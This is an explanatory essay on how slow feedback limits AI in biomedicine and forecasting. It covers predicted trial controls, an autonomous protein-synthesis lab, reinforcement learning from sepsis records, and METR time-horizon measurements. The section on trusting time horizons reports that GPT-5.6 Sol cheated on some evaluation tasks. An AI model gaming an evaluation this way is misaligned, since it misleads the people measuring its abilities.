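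Companies also use the term for a simpler idea, a prediction of how each trial participant would have fared without the treatment. The investigators still assign people at random to treatment or control, but they subtract each person's predicted outcome before comparing the groups, much as Hemo and colleagues do to reduce noise. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of r, then

patients needed = original number × (1 − r²).

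With r = 0.6, a trial with 500 people per group needs only 320. Errors in the predictions cost precision without biasing the result.

The reduction in patients needed is much smaller for rare events. Suppose half the participants have a 2% risk of a heart attack during the trial, the other half have an 18% risk, and the model predicts each person's risk exactly. The average risk is 10%, so the total variance of the outcome is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The variance between people's risks is 0.08², or 0.0064. This gives an r² of only 0.07, and the rest of the variance is due to chance. Even with perfect risk predictions, the trial needs only about 7% fewer patients.

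A bolder design has no control group and compares treated patients only with the model's predictions. If the predicted average were exactly right, 250 treated patients would give the same precision as 1,000 patients in two equal groups. But if the model predicted that 30% of untreated patients would die, when only 27% would under current care, a drug with no effect would seem to prevent three deaths per 100 patients. Enrolling more patients would not correct this error.

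Neither design shortens the follow-up, because the predictions cover only what happens without the new drug. But smaller trials fill up faster, so a predicted control group can save some recruitment time.

### Five correct forecasts out of six

Several firms now try to predict the result of a trial before it ends. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters story from October, describes BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen that simulates patients from genetic data. In July, before the results were out, the firm gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. By October, it had been right about five of six.

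| Drug | Condition | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran | Muscular dystrophy | Failure | Failure |
| Moderna and Merck's vaccine | Melanoma | Success | Success |
| Wainua | Heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab | Heart disease | Failure | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's vaccine | Pneumococcal disease | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen | Heart disease | Success | Failure |

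Some of these forecasts were impressive. Novartis expected peak sales of $5 billion a year from del-desiran, and its shares fell 11% when the trial failed. But six forecasts are very few for judging accuracy. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, and if ten firms tossed coins, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them did so. If a weak benefit counts as a failure, four of the six trials failed, so always predicting failure would have been right four times. The firm's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. It would take around 40 forecasts to distinguish a method that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time.

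Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol carrier in the blood, but it did not reduce heart attacks or strokes. BioinvestGPT's simulation failed to predict this result. The firm's co-founder told Reuters that the simulation had the mechanism wrong because it ignored inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. The firm found this error after the trial had failed.

BioinvestGPT's next forecasts are for trials with results due by the end of 2026. It predicts that Biogen's litifilimab will fail in lupus and that Takeda's zasocitinib will fail in two bowel diseases. Biogen's Diana Gallagher objected that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm that relies on past data may be prone to predicting failure. Her objection is fair, and the results may not settle it, because a method with this bias would often be right because of the bias alone.

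A simulator that reliably predicted trial results would still be valuable. Beasley reports that regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates and that some simulations take a month or less. A company that skips a five-year trial of a drug bound to fail can start testing a better one five years sooner, though the better drug still needs its own five-year trial.

### Evidence in proportion to the decision

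Regulators judge whether a simulator is good enough for a stated purpose, which they call its context of use, rather than whether it is accurate in general. This principle comes from a 2018 engineering standard for medical devices, and the FDA extended it in 2023 guidance. In January 2026, an international body of drug regulators adopted ICH M15, the first shared guideline on using models in drug development. A company must state the question, the context of use, how much the decision depends on the model, and what happens if the model is wrong. The last two together determine the risk, and a higher risk requires stronger evidence.

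The FDA could reasonably accept a diabetes simulator that underestimated low blood sugar because the simulator was used only to choose which algorithms went on to human trials, where doctors could watch for the problem and intervene within minutes. If a company wanted to sell a pump without any human trial, the same simulator would need far better evidence behind it. A simulator that replaced the final trial of a drug people take for decades to slow ageing would need the strongest evidence, because a wrong decision could harm millions of people before anyone noticed, but it would also have the least data to support it.

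Practice lags behind the rules. For each of five organs, Balmus and colleagues picked the study that came closest to meeting the requirements of ICH M15, and only one of the five, SIRIUS, had stated its context of use. They rated the consequences of a wrong SIRIUS forecast as low to medium, because the forecast complements a trial that is already running and does not inform guidelines or clinical decisions. They also note that the new rules are largely untested on models that combine cells, tissues and whole organs.

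### How close any of them comes to ageing

| Simulator | Outcome in the check | Period that the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| UVA/Padova | Blood sugar | About a day |
| Heart-cell models | Known risk of a dangerous rhythm | Immediate effect of a drug |
| DILIsym | Signs of liver damage | 12 weeks |
| Hall's model | Body weight | Two years |
| AlphaFold | Shape of a protein | None, since the shape is fixed |
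| Virtual cells | Gene activity | Days, up to about two weeks |
| SIRIUS | Heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease | Five years, on a related drug |

None of these checks measures a treatment's effect on lifespan. Some of Li and colleagues' datasets include supposed anti-ageing compounds, but the outcome is gene activity a few days later. SIRIUS comes closest because heart disease is a leading cause of death in old age, but it covers only that disease and depends on decades of cholesterol trials. An equivalent model of ageing would need completed trials of drugs that slow ageing in people, and there are none.

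A learned model in the style of AlphaFold would need an archive of past results to train on. AlphaFold had 170,000 protein structures, while the Interventions Testing Program has mouse lifespan results for 66 agents. Austad and colleagues estimate that each study costs $100,000 to $300,000, so testing 1,000 more agents would cost $100 million to $300 million. If enough laboratories ran the studies in parallel, all the results would arrive in about four years. It is unclear whether 1,000 examples would be enough, and they would still be about mice. Jacob Kimmel of the longevity company NewLimit told the publication Transformer that there is no practical way to collect lifespan measurements in primates on a large scale.

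## AI systems that learn from laboratories and patients

Some AI systems learn from real experiments and patients rather than from a simulator, in loops that last from about a day to many years. Training on the results can change the model's weights, as in the software-repair experiment. Another method leaves the weights fixed and gives the model the earlier results to use when planning the next experiment. This works with only a few results, but the model can use them in its next project only if someone supplies them again. Training has a lasting effect but can take thousands of scored attempts.

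### Six rounds of protein synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break bacteria open, keep the extract that contains the protein-making machinery, and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and energy sources. The ingredients interact, so it is hard to find the cheapest mixture without trying thousands.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find mixtures that make a protein at lower cost and higher yield. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, with 78 mixtures on each plate and four copies of each mixture. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots prepared the mixtures, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured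 how brightly they glowed, which indicates how much of the fluorescent test protein they made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next plates. In six months, the laboratory completed six rounds, with 480 plates and almost 30,000 mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

The loop did not update GPT-5's weights, so the model only planned. Smith and colleagues note that the laboratory produced enough data for reinforcement learning.

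People also contributed a good deal to the result. Early in the first round, copies of the same mixture gave very different yields until the staff changed some of the stock solutions. After the third round, they improved the bacterial extract, switched to a different DNA template, and gave GPT-5 a web browser, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but because these changes came at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

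By the published figures, most of the saving per litre came from quantities that GPT-5 did not choose. Extract and DNA account for over 90% of the cost of the earlier record mixture. That mixture contained 30% extract, while the robotic procedure fixed the share at 25% for every mixture and used about 40% less DNA. The cost per litre fell by about $390, of which cheaper reagents explain only about $65. GPT-5 found mixtures that gave more protein despite containing less of the expensive ingredients, though the improved extract may have helped here too. The team compared its yields with the published result for the record mixture and did not report making that mixture again in its own laboratory.

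The recipes transferred only partly to other proteins. The team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve others and detected nine, six of them in amounts visible on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work optimised recipes for a single protein and that people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocol.

### Designing proteins and interpreting X-rays

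In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its models could design proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which designs to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. Of 322 designs, 35 (11%) bound. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

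In another experiment, the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 versions bound. This rate was presumably higher than the earlier one because the original nanobodies already bound their targets. The two experiments were separate tests, not successive rounds of learning, because the second set a new task instead of revising the designs that had failed earlier. The laboratory results were used to check the designs, not to train the models. Binding can also be measured soon after the protein is made.

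Periodic Labs, founded by Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, has gone further and used laboratory data to change a model's weights. In September 2026, it released Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters, as 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports. The company had trained the model further on data from its own laboratory to interpret the X-ray patterns that reveal how atoms are arranged in a material. Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on the company's own test. However, a model can interpret measurements well without having learned which experiment to try next.

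Fedus argues that a company that wants an AI scientist has to do real experiments. Published results rarely include failures, papers leave out important details, and two groups can get different results from the same experiment. A model can use this literature and physical simulations to narrow the possibilities, but it still needs an experiment to find out which is true. He chose materials partly because experiments on them are fairly quick and many already have good simulators. By the same criteria, ageing would be one of the worst fields to start with.

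Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* gives an idea of how far computation gets without a laboratory. Seven language models searched for new insulating materials that conduct heat well enough for stacked computer chips, and quantum-mechanical calculations checked their proposals. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run. But across all seven models, only one material had a plausible synthesis route. The company is now trying to make the materials in its own laboratory.

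### Exercise suggestions over 36 weeks

Experiments with people usually give slower feedback. ADAPT, a planned trial of 150 heart patients in rehabilitation, is scheduled to begin in autumn 2026 and will use reinforcement learning to time exercise suggestions for about 75 of them. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* explains that the aim is to make people feel better about exercise, in the hope that they will keep doing it. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the system will decide whether to send a suggestion to the person's phone. A weekly questionnaire will supply the reward, and the system will try to maximise the total score over 36 weeks.

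Each participant therefore provides up to 432 decisions but at most 36 outcomes, and some outcomes will be missing because people skip questionnaires. After a first week of random suggestions, the system updates each participant's own policy every Monday night. These policies are small statistical models, so they can learn something from a few dozen outcomes.

The researchers built a simulator from an earlier 12-week trial with random suggestions, so that they could choose among learning methods before the new trial. Of the 43 people who completed the earlier trial, they left out eight with too little data and seven whose scores were already too high to improve much. For the other 28, they fitted equations for how suggestions affect steps, mood and interest in the app, and how these affect the weekly score. They then simulated each person 100 times and checked how many real measurements fell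 inside the range that should contain 95% of them.

| Measurement | Share inside the 95% range |
|---|---|
| Weekly score for feelings about exercise | 92.7% |
| Steps in the four hours after a decision | 89.9% |
| Expected enjoyment of exercise | 93.8% |
| App use, tracker wear and survey completion | 97.7% |

These shares are close to 95%, but they come from the people whose data the researchers used to fit the equations, so they don't show how well the simulator would predict anyone else. The range may also be so wide that it contains most measurements without being very informative. The more serious limitation is that the earlier trial lasted 12 weeks and the new one will last 36, so the earlier data can't show whether people get tired of the suggestions in month five.

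The researchers used the simulator to compare discount factors. A discount factor, γ, sets how much weight the learner gives to later rewards, so a score k weeks further ahead counts γ<sup>k</sup> times as much. A score ten weeks further ahead counts about a thousandth as much with γ = 0.5 and about a third as much with γ = 0.9. Suppose a suggestion lowers this week's score by 1 point because it is annoying, but forms a habit that adds 0.4 points in each of the next five weeks, for a net gain of 1 point. The learner doesn't send the suggestion if γ = 0.5, because the later gains then count for only 0.39 points, less than the 1-point loss, but it does if γ = 0.9, because they count for 1.47 points.

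In the simulated trials, γ = 0.9 gave better total scores than γ = 0.5, but by itself it did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Looking further ahead did not reveal which of the week's twelve decisions had helped. The version that beat random sending divided each weekly score among the twelve decisions according to what followed them, such as the number of steps in the next four hours, and also gave credit when people found the app more useful. The gain was small unless the researchers assumed that suggestions have a large effect.

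The comparison covered 200 simulated trials of 75 people each, or more than 10,000 years of simulated participation. The real trial can't produce its first 36-week result before summer 2027.

Trials have tested reinforcement learning on outcomes that arrive sooner. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) used it to choose text messages for people with diabetes. Electronic pill bottles gave the system daily feedback on whether people had taken their tablets. Over six months, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in the control group, but the trial had only 60 participants and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 27.1.

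### Learning from hospital records

Offline reinforcement learning can use hospital records to learn a treatment policy without new trials, so it avoids the wait for treatments that doctors have already tried. In a common version, the learner estimates a value for each combination of a patient's state and a treatment:

value of a treatment = average of (reward + γ × value of the best treatment in the next state).

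The average covers every record in which a doctor gave that treatment in that state. The learned policy then picks the treatment with the highest value.

The learner can overestimate treatments that doctors rarely gave. If only one patient received a very high dose, and that patient survived, the dose appears to work every time. Because the formula picks the treatment with the best estimate, it tends to pick overestimated ones, just as a search in a simulator does. In an ordinary trial, the learner would try the dose again and discover the mistake. An offline learner can't, so designers usually lower its estimates for rare treatments or forbid them. Extra records may not be enough when the horizon is long, as the robot experiments with a billion recorded steps showed.

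Off-policy evaluation uses the records to estimate how well a new policy would do before anyone follows it. The basic method, importance sampling, uses records in which doctors happened to make the same choices as the new policy, and gives more weight to those in which the match was less likely. For each record,

weight = product over all steps of (chance that the new policy makes the recorded choice ÷ chance that the doctors made it).

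If the new policy picks a single treatment at each step, one disagreement with the doctors reduces a record's weight to zero. Suppose the policy agrees with the doctors half the time at each step. After ten steps, only one record in 1,024 matches, and it is weighted to represent all 1,024. An archive of 17,000 patients would leave about 17. If a fifth of those 17 died, the 95% margin of error on the death rate would be about 19 percentage points, too wide to tell a good policy from a dangerous one.

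| Agreement with doctors at each step | Records left after 10 steps | Records left after 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0004% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 35% | 15% |
| 99% | 90% | 83% |

The method therefore works best for policies that differ little from current practice, which have the least room to improve on it. Researchers can instead fit a simulator to all the records and run the new policy in it, but then the simulator's errors affect the result. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches and can give the right answer on average if either the simulator or the estimate of the doctors' choices is correct. They still need enough records of the treatments the new policy would use.

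### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known attempt concerned sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy learned from about 17,000 stays in intensive care. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, with a new decision every four hours for up to 72 hours. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Off-policy evaluation on records of about 79,000 stays at other American hospitals gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' decisions.

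Deaths were also least frequent among patients whose doses had matched the policy's recommendations. But a useless policy could produce the same pattern, because the sickest patients tend to get the most extreme doses. A policy that recommended moderate doses to everyone would mostly match the doses of patients who were likely to survive anyway.

Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues (2019) set out the main objections in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. They asked how many patient records contribute to an evaluation after a long series of decisions. If the learned policy had a 50% chance of agreeing with the doctors at each of 18 steps, an archive of 17,000 patients would probably contribute none. They also asked whether the learner has all the information that doctors used.

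Confounding can reverse a conclusion when records omit information that doctors used to choose treatments. For example, 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients might have identical records, although a doctor at the bedside can tell them apart. Without a certain drug, 10% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones die, and the drug lowers both figures by 5 percentage points. Doctors give it to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. The death rate is then 21% among treated patients and 14% among the rest, so a learner would wrongly conclude that the drug increases the risk of death.

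Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four kinds of hazardous dosing decision and found that the AI Clinician made three of them less often than doctors did. They then changed the reward to penalise such decisions and trained a safer version. The study again used patient records, so it shows that the policy avoids certain known mistakes but doesn't establish whether it saves lives.

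The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors usually gave. CLOVERS, an American randomised trial, tested something close to this advice by assigning 1,563 sepsis patients to receive either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid. Within 90 days, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. A large benefit from the general advice is therefore unlikely, but the AI Clinician could still help by adjusting doses to each patient.

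Newer studies of patient records address narrower questions. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to start one additional drug, vasopressin. Because each patient starts the drug only once, far more records match the rule than would match a policy that sets two doses every four hours. Under the rule, 87% of patients would have received the drug, while doctors gave it to 31%. After statistical adjustment, patients whose treatment resembled the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. The adjustment covers only what the records contain, so unrecorded differences in severity could explain some or all of the gap.

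Prospective tests, in which doctors apply a learned policy to new patients, are easier when outcomes appear quickly. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), researchers in China tested an insulin policy learned from hospital records on 16 inpatients. The patients' average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The study had no control group, and blood sugar often falls in hospital, so the result is mainly evidence that the policy was workable under supervision.

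### What automation speeds up

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Robots can make tests cheaper and start them sooner. GPT-5's six rounds of protein synthesis took six months, although one 20-hour reaction per round adds up to only five days. The other 97% of the time went to preparing materials, running plates through the machines, fixing problems and analysing results. The team had cut this extra time considerably by the end, when three rounds took two months.

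The table shows how much faster a round would be if automation and better organisation cut 90% of the time spent on everything except waiting for the outcome. The protein synthesis figures are based on the last three rounds, and the sepsis trial figures are based on the period from the first enrolment in 2018 to publication in 2023. The mouse and human figures are the earlier estimates.

| Case | Wait for the outcome | Other time | Speed-up |
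|---|---|---|---|
| Protein synthesis | 20 hours | about 19 days | about 7 times |
| Sepsis trial (CLOVERS) | 90 days | about 4.6 years | about 7 times |
| Mouse lifespan study | 3 years | 1 year | 1.3 times |
| Human trial counting deaths | 5 years | 1 year | 1.2 times |

The sepsis trial had a short biological wait but took almost four years to enrol its patients. More hospitals could speed up enrolment, but a laboratory robot can't. The exercise trial has hardly any handling time left to remove, because its policy already updates itself every week. It lasts 36 weeks because the researchers want to know whether people's feelings about exercise improve over that period.

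Even the part of the wait that can be removed will not disappear at once. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), today's remotely operated laboratories can automate particular procedures but not the range of tasks that a human researcher performs. Experts interviewed for the report expected systems that design molecules, test them and retrain the model in a continuous automatic cycle within two to five years. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes robots that work around the clock while people still deal with their faults. Analysis can also become a bottleneck. Soon after Periodic Labs set up its first small laboratory, its scientists told Fedus that they could not make sense of all the data it produced. AI may well solve that problem, and a laboratory that tests materials could then complete many more rounds a year.

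## How forecasting models count the time of a feedback loop

People who forecast AI progress also have to decide how to measure the burden of a slow feedback loop. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model measures it in computation, while a model that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in August 2026 measures it in calendar time. The two measures give very different results for a mouse study.

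### Effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra gave most weight to a group of hypotheses in which the model does roughly as much computation as a human brain. They use the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P<sup>α</sup>.

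F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the experience a model running at human speed would process in one second. Cotra's central value is 10<sup>16</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. K × P<sup>α</sup> is the number of samples the model needs to learn from, where P is the number of adjustable weights and K and α are constants estimated from earlier research. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each sample. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse.

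The computation is proportional to H. With 10<sup>15</sup> samples of one second each, the formula gives 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, the low end of Cotra's median estimates. If each sample lasts a subjective year, or about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, it gives 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP, near the high end. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

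The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A customer-service call lasts several minutes, but a good reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Much of the training also teaches the model to write sensible English, which can be tested on a word or two. Cotra's argument for long horizons was that natural selection may have shaped some human abilities through generations that each lasted years. A model that needed those abilities might need similarly long samples.

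Effective horizon length counts the model's experience, while outcome latency is measured in calendar time. Cotra notes that training with long horizons would have to run the network thousands of times a second, since it would take too long at human speed. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year takes under nine hours. Suppose a model reasons for ten minutes about which drug to test on mice, then does nothing for three years while the mice age. The effective horizon is about ten minutes, so the sample adds very little computation, but the outcome latency is still three years, and a faster computer doesn't reduce it. Cotra's formula was never meant for this case and would badly underestimate how long such training takes.

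### Why the 2020 forecast was too late

Cotra's model centred on the 2050s, which now looks decades too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress, citing John Crox's 2025 comparison of predicted and actual growth in effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency). Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Most of the difference came from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of growing 1.3 times as she had assumed.

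Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The table shows when effective compute would reach each end of Cotra's range if it grew from that level at a constant rate. This calculation is much cruder than hers.

| Computation needed | Growing 3.6 times a year | Growing 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP (horizon of about a second) | 2034 | 2028 |
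| 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP (horizon of several months) | 2047 | 2035 |

A horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same forecast as Cotra's weighted average, so the retrospective concludes that the choice of horizon hardly mattered. But the horizon accounts for seven of the fifteen powers of ten between GPT-3 and the upper estimate, so anyone convinced that long horizons were necessary would have added 13 years to the forecast at Cotra's growth rate, or 7 at the actual one.

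### From one-hour tasks to week-long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can handle. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the time horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

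In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at that rate, and 20 months had passed.

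A time horizon measures human labour, not outcome latency. METR points out that models usually solve its tasks much faster than people do, so a programming task that takes a person a week can return a score within hours.

Models reached this point although most of their training used very short samples. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each sample has a horizon of one token. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses longer tasks, but Liu and colleagues, for example, allowed at most 90 minutes for each software repair. If the computation needed to learn a skill were proportional to the length of the task, week-long tasks should have taken far more computation to learn.

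*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, gives one reason to doubt that the computation needed to learn a task grows in proportion to how long feedback takes (the horizon length). Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second and running a company gives it over months or years, so under that formula learning to run a company would take up to 10<sup>8</sup> times as much computation. But a model can learn most of what it needs from short tasks and then practise on progressively longer ones. A person learning to run a company also gets much of the useful feedback within days. The researcher tentatively concludes that horizon length is too hard to measure to be useful for forecasting computation.

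Long tasks may also consist largely of short ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people, but most software projects that take many months can be split into pieces of a few weeks. If agents can do those pieces and keep good enough records, they could make progress on a project of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task. In January 2026, she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she had raised this to over 100 hours. The November result is between these two predictions.

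Better reliability could explain part of the trend without any change in how models plan. If a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, halving that chance doubles the time horizon. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that models have also become more persistent, so they no longer give up on tasks that need hundreds of steps. He adds that fixing serious bugs in training software may have saved enough computation to cover what the longer tasks need. These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

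*METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. By this account, reinforcement learning brought fast gains while it used a small share of the computing budget, and those gains will be harder to sustain once the share is large. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent to growth of about ten times a year.

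### How far to trust the time horizons

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are also scarce. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used in mid-2026 took people 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs. It was 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

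Equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

Results also vary widely by kind of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require working with others. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

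*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case against applying these numbers to ordinary work. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models handle inside the company and 41 times as long as those at Google. His central estimate for OpenAI at the start of September is about 12 minutes.

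The length of task that agents can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. If failures depended only on a task's length, such agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, not 12 minutes. Some short tasks probably fail for other reasons, such as missing background knowledge. The type of work matters too, since the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

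The measurements support a rapid rise in the length of well-defined, checkable tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about work whose success is hard to define or takes years to confirm.

### One bit per attempt

A model may also learn less from longer tasks for the same computation. Ord argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), measuring information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

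A language model chooses each token from a list of 50,000 to 100,000, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned which tokens are common and what the preceding text implies, it can predict the next token much better, and Ord estimates that the token then provides about 3 bits of information. He checks this against GPT-4, whose roughly 10<sup>12</sup> weights can store about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. It trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, which also comes to about 3 bits per token.

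Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score reveals nothing until the attempt is over. If the chance of passing is p, the score then provides

−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail outcome provides an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of success is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. The model therefore gets an average of at most one bit for all the tokens it wrote during the attempt.

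| Training | Tokens per attempt | Most information per token | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits | |
| Long reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times less |
| Tasks that take people about 1.5 hours | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times less |

Ord's token counts for reinforcement learning are rough, because the companies rarely publish them. He stresses that his figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt, though probably only a few useful ones. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a fix worked always helps a model learn to repair software, but the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters.

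Ord suggests that reinforcement learning has worked so well, despite its low information per token, because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining gives a model its breadth. He therefore expected fewer gains in areas that companies had not trained for. METR's finding that models still lag on judgement is consistent with this, but tasks that require judgement also lack a clear score to train on, so low information per token may not be the cause. It did not stop time horizons from growing quickly in the year after he wrote.

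In ageing research, by contrast, information is scarce because too few experiments have finished, so more computing power wouldn't relieve the shortage. The mouse programme took 21 years to test 66 compounds and found that 17 lengthened life. By the formula above, those 66 yes-or-no results contain at most 54 bits, about as much as 18 tokens of pretraining. Survival curves and tissue samples contain far more information than the yes-or-no results.

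### The missing records of long projects

Another argument from 2025 was that AI would run out of suitable training data before it ran out of computation. It was directed at *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a "superhuman coder" appears by March 2027 and makes AI research five times as fast. Such a system would have to work reliably on projects lasting months. According to the argument, training it would require complete records of long projects, including the failed attempts, feedback and revisions, and almost no such records exist. Companies would have to pay people to create them, which could delay progress by a few years to several decades.

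One of the argument's premises is that long projects require a model to handle inputs of at least a million tokens, and models of the time became much less accurate well before that. This was a real weakness, but Cotra's point about dividing up projects suggests that agents could avoid it by working on separate pieces and writing down what the others need to know, so that no single agent has to read everything.

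Skill on short tasks has so far carried over to long ones surprisingly well, contrary to the argument's second premise. The time horizon was about an hour when critics first made the argument, and it is now about a week. By March 2026, agents had also written a web browser and a compiler. Cotra notes that such projects would take a person weeks or months, though their goals were unusually well specified.

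The weakest premise is that people must produce the records. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own records by attempting tasks. This works for a long software project if tests can check the result. Reinforcement learning is probably why the shortage hasn't had the predicted effect, although companies publish too little about their training data for outsiders to be sure.

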